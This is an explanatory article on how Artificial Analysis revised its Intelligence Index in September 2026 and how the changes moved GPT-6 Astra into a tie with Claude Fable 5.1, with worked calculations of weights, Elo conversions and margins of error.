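# Artificial Analysis's September 2026 revisions of its Intelligence Index and GPT-6 Astra's tie for first place

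## The index, the two models and the events of 3 to 9 September 2026

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and publishes the results. Its Intelligence Index combines a language model's results on about ten tests into one score, which the company shows as a whole number and uses to rank models. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which entered the ranking five points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in the index twice. Version 4.2, on 4 September, moved Astra up to second place, and version 4.3, on 7 September, tied it with Fable 5.1 for first place at 53 points.

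Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, compares models and the firms that host them on quality, price and speed, for readers choosing among them. In September 2026 its charts drew on 644 entries. The company's Intelligence Index dates from January 2024. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as mainly a text-based test in English that has limitations and may not suit every use. The company still considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other metric.

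Developers and journalists use the index as well as buyers. Developers give Artificial Analysis early access to their models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, and journalists use the index to check developers' claims. When a Meta executive called Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 model "better than" an OpenAI rival in September 2026, SiliconANGLE warned that companies can easily game the tests they publish, and cited the model's Intelligence Index score of 62 as independent evidence. Much of the index's appeal is this independence, because developers choose which results to put in their launch announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* featured scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, neither of which is in the index. An outside firm that runs the same tests on every model and reports one number gives readers a simple ranking,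 but that ranking depends on which tests the firm picks and how it weights them.

### Basic concepts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading. Some benchmarks in the index consist of questions with short answers. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a collection of difficult academic questions. Others require the model to carry out work. In Terminal-Bench, the model operates a computer by typing commands, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes every automated test.

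A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models all score so near the top that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, had reached this point by September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 94% on it but was four or five points behind Fable 5.1 in the index as a whole, as Artificial Analysis's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) shows. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in version 4.2 of the index.

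Another weakness is that developers can train on public test material, either deliberately or because it appears in the text they collect. A model may then score well because it has seen the answers. The remedy is a private (or "held-out") test set, whose questions or answers the evaluator doesn't publish. In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that 40% of the index now uses such material, double the previous share. The drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust the firm that holds them.

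Most recent models also have an effort level, a setting that determines how much they reason before answering. Models reason in text, and the customer pays for the tokens (words or pieces of words) they produce. Higher settings therefore tend to give better answers but cost more. Fable 5.1 has five settings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the model on 1 September, its scores ranged from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, which used eleven times as many output tokens as low. That eight-point range is larger than the five-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra two days later. A score is hard to interpret without its effort level, and the headline comparisons between Fable 5.1 and Astra use the max setting for both.

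Fable 5.1's entry also carries the label "with fallback". Anthropic's safeguards block some requests to its Fable models, including some that occur in tests. An evaluator can score a blocked task as a failure or let a second model answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a choice between a "pure" measurement of the model and a "practical" one that includes refusals and substitutes. Artificial Analysis chose the practical measurement. It recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks for the earlier Claude Fable 5, most of them science questions. The substitutes for Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, produced about 4% of the output tokens, so a small part of Fable 5.1's score comes from other Anthropic models.

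A model cannot type commands or open files by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and repeats this until the model finishes or reaches a limit. An agentic score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and the choice of harness can affect the result. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59% in the Intelligence Index, where every model runs in the same simple harness, and 56% in Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, where it ran in OpenAI's own product, Codex. Other differences between the two set-ups may contribute to that gap.

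### The three models

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap" and suggesting that people might one day see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Only a limited set of organizations had access on launch day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get it within days. Astra was priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

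GPT-5.6 Sol was Astra's predecessor and the strongest model in a family that also included the cheaper Terra and Luna. It had been near the top of the index all summer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed it at 59 on 10 July, one point behind Claude Fable 5. When Astra launched, Sol cost $4 and $20 per million tokens, and Astra cost two and a half times as much.

Claude Fable 5.1 had led the ranking for two days when Astra appeared with the same basic prices. Fable's score of 66 was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured, three points above Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic. At max effort, Fable cost $3.76 per index task, compared with $0.95 for Sol, partly because it generated so much text.

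### From 3 to 9 September

Astra launched on a Thursday, under version 4.1.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the company's page for the model at its highest setting, gave it 61, the same score as its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI described Astra as a new generation, but by this measure it was no improvement, although at $1.67 per task it cost less than half as much as Fable 5.1. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in the French trade press the next day, reported that independent tests by Artificial Analysis and another evaluator, Vals AI, had found no major advance, but credited the model with strength in agentic programming and far fewer hallucinations.

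Press accounts put Astra's starting position at fifth, while the company's page for the model had it eighth out of 202. Both can be right, because they count different things. If each model appears once, at its best setting, four stood above Astra on 3 September: Fable 5.1 (66), Opus 5 (63), Fable 5 (62) and Muse Spark 1.3 (62). Astra shared fifth place with Sol and with Grok 4.6, a model from SpaceXAI. The company's site, however, lists each effort level separately. Its change log for 3 September has six evaluations of Astra, one without reasoning and five from low to max. Counted this way, Fable 5.1 takes at least two of the places above Astra, with 66 at max and 65 at the next setting down. The remaining places probably went to other settings of the leading models, or to entries that also displayed 61 but were slightly higher before rounding. The 202 are only part of the full list, since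 the page compares a proprietary model with others in its price range.

On Friday, 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, which added two new tests of professional work and shifted weight toward private test sets. The company said it had held back changes to keep the index stable through recent launches, but that the leading models were now advancing too fast to wait for version 5. Fable 5.1 still led, and Astra was second, now four points above Sol instead of level with it. The announcement gives this order and the four-point gap, but no overall scores. The scores of 57 for Fable 5.1 and 55 for Astra come from a secondary report. They fit the announced order and, with the four-point gap, would put Sol at about 51.

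Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on Monday, 7 September, with version 4.3 of the index. This version replaced two tests, one of coding in a terminal and one of customer service in banking, with a harder terminal test and a broader test of office workflows. Artificial Analysis reported 53 for both Fable 5.1 and Astra, followed by Opus 5 (51), Fable 5 (50), Muse Spark 1.3 (48) and Sol (47). It posted the same scores on X. Astra was in second place in version 4.2, although some later accounts say the tie occurred in that version.

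| Index version | Date | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | In force on 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 | Joint fifth by model; eighth on its model page |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 57 (secondary report) | 55 (secondary report) | About 51 (inferred) | Second |
| 4.3 | 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 | Joint first |

Scores fell because the new tests were harder than those they replaced, not because the models became worse. Fable 5.1 lost thirteen points in less than a week, but a score is comparable only with others from the same version. Even a modest revision can shift scores across the index. In August, with version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis had changed the models that grade three of its tests and updated the questions and grading of a fourth. Between 10 July and early September, Sol rose from 59 to 61, Fable 5 from 60 to 62 and Muse Spark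 1.1 from 51 to 53. Three models from three developers are unlikely to have improved by exactly two points each, so the revision is the more likely cause. The gaps between models in the table therefore matter more than the scores themselves. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra went from five points to about two and then to none, while Astra's lead over Sol went from none to about four and then to six.

Under version 4.3, the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1, roughly double each model's cost a week earlier. Their relative cost hardly changed. Astra cost about 44% as much as Fable 5.1 on launch day, before the revisions brought their scores level, and about 43% as much after the second revision.

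On 9 September the company rewrote its launch-day article on Astra. The original had reported a score of 61, equal to Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Its replacement, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), reports the tie at 53, six points above Sol, and does not mention the earlier result. It also announces a second tie, at 62 points each, in the Coding Agent Index. By then the company had added the new terminal test to that index too, as it had promised two days before. Updating the article to match the current index is defensible, since the old scores no longer appeared in the ranking, but a reader who follows a link from a news story of 3 or 4 September finds a different score and verdict from the ones the journalist saw.

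The tie had ended by 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index with Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 and Astra second at 57. By 17 November both companies had replaced the models that tied in September, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

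## How the Intelligence Index turns test results into one number

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs a model through each test, grades the answers, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplies it by a fixed weight. The index score is the sum of these products:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the model's score on a component, w is that component's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A test with a weight of 10% can therefore contribute at most 10 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had that weight in version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored 59.1% on it, which contributed 5.9 of Astra's 53 points.

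### Running and grading the tests

The number of attempts a model gets at each task depends on the test. In its methodology for version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis lists three attempts per task in Terminal-Bench and five in GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents. Models get one attempt per task in AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, two tests of office work, and one per question in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Most results are "pass@1" scores, the share of all attempts that succeed, so a model that solves a task in two of three attempts gets two-thirds of the credit for it.

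Repeats matter because models do not give the same answer every time. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and at 0.6 two runs can produce different answers. If a request fails for technical reasons, the company retries it up to 30 times. If every available service for a proprietary model blocks a question, the model may lose credit for it, but the company considers this effect immaterial.

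Code grades some tests, such as Terminal-Bench. Other tests need a language model to grade them, because a correct answer can take many forms. For Humanity's Last Exam, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and checks whether the response matches the reference answer.

| Component in version 4.3 | Weight | Score that enters the index | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
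| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Converted Elo rating | Language models |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | Converted Elo rating | Language models |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Average share of objectives completed | Code |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of attempts that pass every check | Code |
| SciCode | 10% | Share of programming sub-problems solved | Code |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly | Language model |
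| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 100% minus the hallucination rate | Language model |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | Share of attempts that meet every criterion | Language model |
| AA-LCR | 5% | Share of questions answered correctly | Language model |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly | Language model |
| CritPt | 10% | Share of physics problems solved | Code |

Language models thus graded components worth 65% of the index. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, which together made up 30%. It only compared answers with a reference, which left little room to favor OpenAI's models. Judging which of two reports is better leaves more room for bias, so for AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and draws one of the three for each decision.

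### How an Elo rating becomes a percentage

GDPval-AA v2 and AA-Briefcase ask for reports, spreadsheets and similar files, which often have no single correct answer. A judging model compares the files that two models produced for the same task, without seeing the models' names, and picks the better set or calls a tie. AA-Briefcase also has a rubric, and Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into simulated matches. It then calculates an Elo rating for each model from these comparisons.

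On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their matches. For example, *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, lists July 2026 ratings of 1890 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1769 for GPT-5.5 on the test's original scale. That 121-point gap implies that Opus would win about 67% of the time.

An Elo rating has no natural minimum or maximum, so it cannot go straight into an average of percentages. The company converts it with a simple rule:

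score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A rating of 500 or less becomes 0%, a rating of 2500 or more becomes 100%, and every 100 Elo points between them add 5 percentage points. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 in June, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 on GDPval-AA v2 and Opus 4.8 had 1638. These ratings become 65.9% and 56.9%, which added 13.2 and 11.4 points to the index at the test's 20% weight in that version. The difference of 1.8 points was nearly half of Fable 5's four-point lead overall.

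These percentages are converted Elo ratings, not the share of tasks a model completed. On the scale introduced in June, the work of human professionals had a rating of 1000, which the rule converts to 25%. That left three-quarters of the range for models whose work the judges prefer to that of professionals. A range of 1000 Elo points instead of 2000 would have doubled the gap between any two models, unless one of them reached a limit.

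When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the index, it also freezes the rating it uses for that model's index score. Otherwise, index scores would drift, because a model's rating depends on the other models in the comparison and changes as new ones are added. Fable 5's rating on the public GDPval-AA v2 leaderboard fell from 1818 to about 1756 between mid-June and July, according to systems-analysis.ru. Without the freeze, its index score would have dropped by 0.6 points, even though the model had not changed.

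Because ratings are frozen, the index may compare one model's rating from June with another's from September, each measured against a different set of rivals. This problem should be small for models that arrive close together, as Fable 5.1 and Astra did. Freezing also prevents outsiders from recalculating the index exactly. In *AA Intelligence Index*, the notes to an online gallery of language-model designs, Raschka (2026) notes that the published AA-Briefcase rating can change after the official total has used the old one. Raschka therefore copies the total from Artificial Analysis instead of computing it from the parts.

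The same conversion very probably applied in September. Artificial Analysis's home page labeled its GDPval-AA results "(Elo-500)/2000" in August, under version 4.1.1, and the methodology for version 5.0.1 gives the same rule for AA-Briefcase. The company's version history lists new judges, new anchors for the Elo scales and a new way of fitting the ratings between these dates, but no change to the conversion. A new anchor moves all ratings on a test up or down together, so it can change every model's total score without changing the gaps between models.

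### Accuracy and non-hallucination

AA-Omniscience is the only test that enters the index as two components. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate covers only the remaining questions, and is the share of them on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

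The index uses 1 minus this rate, so a higher number is better. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 40/50, or 80%. At version 4.3's weights, it gets 5 points for accuracy and 1 point for non-hallucination. A second model that answers 45 correctly, gets 11 wrong and declines 44 gets 4.5 points for accuracy and 4 for non-hallucination. Its total is 2.5 points higher, even though its accuracy is lower. A model that declined every question would still get 5 index points.

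Which model scores higher can depend on the weights. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, against 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini led by 13 to 10 on the separate AA-Omniscience score that Artificial Analysis publishes, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. In the Intelligence Index, where accuracy and non-hallucination then each had a weight of 6.25%, the same results added 4.1 points to Gemini's score and 5.3 to Claude's. The weights of version 4.3, which count accuracy twice as much as non-hallucination, would have narrowed Claude's advantage from 1.2 points to 0.4.

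### What happens when a test is replaced

If one test takes the place of another at the same weight, a model's index score changes by

weight × (new score − old score)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a test with a weight of 10%, and 60% on the harder test that replaces it. Its index score falls by 2 points. If a rival with the same index score also had 80% on the old test but gets only 50% on the new one, it loses 3 points and falls a point behind. If the harder test lowered every model's score equally, all the totals would fall, but the gaps between models, and therefore the ranking, would stay the same.

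For the same reason, a saturated test has little effect on the order of the top models, whatever its weight. GPQA Diamond counted for 6% of version 4.1 and added about the same amount to every leading model's total. A score of 94% added 5.6 points, and a score of 91% added 5.5. Shifting that weight to a harder test lowers the totals and usually spreads them out.

This is why scores from different versions are not comparable. It is tempting to look for a conversion, such as subtracting from every old score the 12 points that Claude Opus 5 lost between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, but the earlier change from version 4.0 to 4.1 shows why this fails. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the ranking, preserves the scores of 31 May, which can be set beside those that Artificial Analysis published with version 4.1 in June:

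| Model | Version 4.0 (31 May) | Version 4.1 (16 June) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 stayed one point apart, but the gap between Gemini and Opus grew from four points to ten. Applying a single correction to every model's old score would not have predicted both results, because the number of points each model lost depends on its scores on the tests that changed.

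Artificial Analysis therefore recalculates existing models' scores under the new version, so that the current ranking compares models on the same version of the index. This can take time. Of the models in Raschka's gallery, 87 had a page on the company's site on 2 November 2026, but only 15 of those had a score under version 5.0, which had appeared the previous week. Raschka shows scores from the old and new versions separately and warns that differences between them may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

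### How precise the score is

Even within one version, part of the gap between two models' scores can be due to chance. Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for version 4.0 of the index, based on more than ten repeats on certain models, VentureBeat reported. The company made the same estimate for version 4.2. If it ran the whole index again on the same model, the score should rarely change by more than about a point.

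The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both can be off. If each score has an interval of ±1 point and the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is √2 times as wide, or about ±1.4 points. A measured lead of exactly 2 points is then larger than chance alone would normally produce. But the displayed scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the 57 and 55 in the secondary report on version 4.2 could have been 56.5 and 55.4, or 57.4 and 54.5. A displayed gap of 2 can therefore reflect a measured gap of just over 1 point to just under 3, and the lower part of that range is within the margin of error. Fable 5.1 was probably ahead of Astra under version 4.2, but the displayed scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

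Two models with the same displayed score can also differ by almost a full point before rounding. Under version 4.3, where Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, Fable 5.1 could have scored 53.4 and Astra 52.6, or the reverse. That difference would be too small to show which model is better. Given both rounding and chance, either model could really be ahead by as much as two points, but Astra's six-point lead over Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

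This assumes that "±1%" means one point on the index scale. If the company means 1% of the score, the interval is about ±0.5 for a score of 53 and about ±0.8 for the difference between two such scores. A displayed gap of 2 would then always be larger than the margin of error, but the order of tied models would still be uncertain.

An interval of this size is plausible. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, each run three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Even if every attempt were an independent coin toss, the standard error would be about 3.6 percentage points, which the test's 10% weight reduces to less than 0.4 index points. Errors on the other tests will partly cancel it out. But Artificial Analysis didn't publish the repeated results or the calculation behind the estimate, and critics objected in September that nobody outside the company could check it. The estimate was also based on "certain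 models", and a new model at its highest effort level may vary more than the ones in the experiment. The methodology for version 5.0.1 no longer includes the estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, is more open about this. It states how often it repeats each test, 16 times for most models on GPQA Diamond, and draws an error range around every score.

Running the same 66 tasks again shows how much a model's answers vary, but not how well the model would do on 66 other tasks of the same type. For a model that scores 59%, the choice of tasks could add a standard error of up to 6 percentage points, or 0.6 index points from this test alone. Part of this error cancels out when two models are compared on the same tasks, though not if the selection favors one of them. The interval also excludes uncertainty from the choice of tests, weights and graders, which the company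 changed often in 2026.

### The revisions before September 2026

Artificial Analysis has changed the index frequently since launching it, and had issued two revisions within days of each other before it did so in September 2026. According to its version history, version 2.1 came out on 5 August 2025 and version 2.2 the following day. Version 2.1 added tests of instruction-following and competition mathematics, and version 2.2 added AA-LCR, the company's test of reasoning over long documents. Version 3.0 followed on 2 September 2025 with two tests of agentic work.

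Version 4.0, in January 2026, changed the index more. It dropped three well-known tests, MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which leading models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. The best model solved only 11.5% of CritPt's physics problems, according to VentureBeat. The highest score in the index fell from 73 to about 50. The new version gave equal weight to agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general knowledge.

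In June, version 4.1 moved that balance toward agentic work. Artificial Analysis replaced a terminal test and a customer-service test with harder successors and removed IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it was saturated. GDPval-AA went from one judge to a panel of three, and models could take 250 turns on a task instead of 100. GDPval-AA and the new terminal and banking tests together made up half of the index.

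The August revision, version 4.1.1, kept the same tests and mainly changed the grading, with GPT-5.6 Luna becoming the grader for three of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it chose Luna because its grades agreed strongly with human judgment, and that most models' scores moved by less than a point. The displayed scores of Sol, Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 rose by two points over the summer. If the revision caused those rises, these models were exceptions, because a displayed rise of two points requires an actual rise of more than one. The company described the revision as minor, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the largest increase and more than Fable 5.1's displayed lead over Astra under version 4.2. Version 4.1.1 was in use for 29 days, until the day after Astra's launch.

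## What version 4.2 changed

Version 4.2 moved about a third of the index's weight between tests. Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf with a combined weight of 25%, removed GPQA Diamond, and changed the weight of every test it kept. The old weights in the table are the ones Artificial Analysis published for version 4.1 in June, and its version history lists no change to them in 4.1.1.

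| Component | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.2 | Change in points | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | +15 | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | +10 | No |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 10% | −10 | No |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 5% | −9 | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 10% | −6 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – | −6 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | −2 | No |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 5% | −1 | No |
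| SciCode | 8% | 10% | +2 | No |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | +2 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | +1 | Yes |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | +4 | Solutions |

Version 4.2 cut the weights of agent tests the most. GDPval-AA lost half its weight and the banking test nearly two-thirds. AA-Briefcase offset most of these cuts, so category weights changed less than those of individual tests. Agents, coding and scientific reasoning each lost four percentage points, while the general category, which now included GDP.pdf, rose from 18% to 30%.

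The private tests in the table add up to 40% of the index, as Artificial Analysis said. They made up 18% of the old version, so their share slightly more than doubled. AA-Briefcase accounts for 15 of the 22 added percentage points, and higher weights for AA-Omniscience and CritPt account for the rest. The 40% figure slightly overstates the private share, because the company had already published 600 of the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions.

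### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase imitates office projects that run for several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced it on 18 June, eleven weeks before it entered the index. The test has 91 tasks in four projects, which cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing them. The projects come with nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other, as they would in a real company.

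A typical task asks for a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up. The model works in a sandbox without internet access and can take up to 500 turns. Later tasks build on earlier ones, but the model does not carry its own work forward. Every model can receive the same standard version of the earlier results, so a mistake in week one does not affect its work in week three.

The Elo rating is based on three kinds of grading. The first is a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions. The other two are pairwise comparisons, one of the quality of the analysis and one of the presentation. A polished report with wrong numbers should therefore do well on presentation but badly on the rubric.

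Models still have plenty of room to improve on the test. In June the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model passed more than half of the checks. The stronger models also did worse when they had to read more, passing about 55% of the checks that required only the task prompt but about 40% of those that required five or more files.

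In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 took the first two places, followed by Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis put Astra about 85 Elo points above Sol on 4 September, and about 90 above it in an article on 9 September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The two figures are practically the same, since the confidence intervals on the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, extend roughly ten points on either side of each rating. A lead of 85 to 90 points means Astra should win about 62% of its matches with Sol. Astra scored higher than Sol on the rubric and on the quality of its analysis, but lower on presentation, where Sol led all models.

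### GDP.pdf

GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer a practical question about a long document. It comes from Surge AI, a company that produces training and test data. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes how professionals in ten fields submitted questions from their own work, with the original files. The benchmark excludes questions that a model could answer from general knowledge, and includes a question only if at least two leading models made a serious error on it, such as a wrong final answer or an invented fact.

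The correct answer often depends on a small detail. One task asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The document has a table of announcement dates, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which moves it out of the top five. Most models ignored the footnote and produced a fluent list in the wrong order. In an insurance task, models read the clause that grants coverage but stopped before the exclusions that remove it.

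The set consists of 100 tasks over 4,592 pages, with 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 per task. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. This rule turns small differences between models into larger ones. If a task had 13 independent criteria, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each one would pass about 34% of the time, while a model with a 90% chance would pass about 25% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows why scores are low even for models that get most details right.

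Artificial Analysis reported 33.2% for Astra, 28.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1, based on five attempts at each of the 100 tasks. On 9 September it gave 31% for Astra and 27% for Sol, without explaining the difference. The most likely reason is version 4.3, released in between, which resizes page images in more cases when they exceed a provider's limits, so that the model can receive them. If the company ran the models again for this version, their scores would also have changed by chance. For 500 attempts at a success rate of about 30%, the standard error is up to 2 percentage points, so chance alone could explain drops of about 2 points for Astra and 1 point for Sol. Better image handling would normally raise scores, which makes it more plausible that chance explains at least part of the drops. Astra lost only about 0.2 index points, and its advantage over Sol on this test shrank from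 0.5 to about 0.4 index points.

These scores differ from Surge AI's own. In July, Garre and colleagues reported 30.7% for Sol and 29.8% for Claude Fable 5. Surge AI sends the PDF to the provider, whose software determines how the model receives it. Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and adds page images, to compare the models rather than the providers' document software. The two companies also use different judges.

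The test includes only questions that at least two models got wrong, so a score of 33% does not mean that Astra fails two-thirds of ordinary document work. Garre and colleagues make this point themselves. This kind of selection can also be unfair to the models used in the screening. Surge AI released the test on 14 April, before any of the three models discussed here came out, so it is unlikely to have used them, although it may have used their predecessors.

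### GPQA Diamond and the grading repairs

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, limited to ones that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Experts with doctorates scored 65%, and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Because the test was saturated, removing it hardly changed the gaps between the leading models, but it lowered their totals. GPQA Diamond had added about 5.5 points to each model's total, while GDP.pdf, despite its larger weight, added about three.

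Version 4.2 also corrected faults in the grading of four tests:

- In AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about long documents, the company corrected 16 answer keys and gave the grading model clearer instructions.
- SciCode had failed programs that ran for more than 60 seconds. The new limit is 300 seconds, so correct but slow code now gets credit.
- For GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, the company changed how it selects pairs of models for comparison and reset the anchor of the Elo scale, to keep ratings steadier as new models arrive.

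The corrected answer keys could have changed a model's index score by at most 0.8 points, because they affected 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions and the test had a weight of 5%. They probably changed the gap between two models by much less, since a wrong key penalizes any model that answers correctly. The effect of SciCode's longer time limit is harder to bound. It helped models that write slow code, and SciCode had twice the weight of AA-LCR.

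### New tests or new weights

Most of the drop in Fable 5.1's lead over Astra and nearly all of Astra's new four-point lead over Sol came from changes other than the two new tests.

Astra's five-point lead over Sol on GDP.pdf, at a weight of 10%, added 0.5 points to its lead on the index. Its 85-point Elo lead on AA-Briefcase converts to 4.25 percentage points, which at a weight of 15% added about 0.6. The two new tests therefore accounted for about 1.1 points of Astra's four-point lead, and the older tests, which still made up 75% of the index, accounted for the other 2.9. If Artificial Analysis had made every other change but left out the new tests and scaled the remaining weights up to 100%, Astra would have led by 2.9 / 0.75, or about 3.8 points. Adding the new tests therefore widened its lead by only about 0.2 points.

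The same calculation for Fable 5.1 and Astra is less exact. GDP.pdf gave Astra 0.7 points, and AA-Briefcase favored Fable 5.1 by an amount not given in the announcement's text. On the December leaderboard, which fits the ratings by a later method, Fable 5.1 has 1669 points and Astra is not among the top fifteen entries, the lowest of which has 1653. If Fable 5.1 led by 20 to 100 Elo points, that gave it 0.15 to 0.75 index points, and without the new tests it would have led Astra by 2.6 to 3.4 points overall.

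| | Fable 5.1's lead over Astra | Astra's lead over Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.1.1 | 5 | 0 |
| With the other changes but without the new tests (estimate) | About 3 | About 4 |
| Version 4.2 | About 2 | 4 |

Rounding makes these figures uncertain by a point or more, and those for Fable 5.1 are less certain still because its version 4.2 score comes from a secondary report. The conclusion about Astra and Sol holds whether the actual gap between them was three, four or five points, because the new tests changed it by about half a point at most.

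The middle row of the table combines the effects of the new weights, the removal of GPQA Diamond and the grading repairs, and the weights probably account for most of the total. Astra hallucinated much less than Sol, and its advantage on the two AA-Omniscience components was worth about 2 index points under the old weights and about 2.5 under the new ones. Since the two models were level overall in version 4.1.1, Astra must have trailed Sol by about 2 points on the other tests. GDPval-AA accounted for about half a point of that deficit if the 45-point Elo gap reported on 9 September also applied at launch, and version 4.2 halved that test's weight. Most of the remaining deficit must have come from the banking test, the terminal test or the smaller components, and version 4.2 sharply reduced the weights of the first two.

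Halving the weight of GDPval-AA probably hurt Fable 5.1 as well. Its predecessor, Fable 5, led that test by a wide margin in June, and Astra scored below even Sol on it. If Fable 5.1 was 200 Elo points ahead of Astra, for example, that lead was worth 2 index points at the old weight and 1 at the new one.

### Private tests and model judges

GDP.pdf shows why an evaluator would want private tests. Surge AI published all 100 tasks with their documents and rubrics, which list the facts a correct answer must contain. Astra and Fable 5.1 came out more than four months later, so both developers had time to train on the material. Nothing in the results shows that either did. Astra beat Sol by a similar margin on GDP.pdf and on the private AA-Briefcase, and an OpenAI model was already slightly ahead of Anthropic's best in Surge AI's July results. But readers can't rule it out, and Artificial Analysis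 gave this public test 10% of the index in a version it presented as a defense against gaming. Surge AI's next test, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), released only three of its 70 spreadsheet tasks, to prevent contamination.

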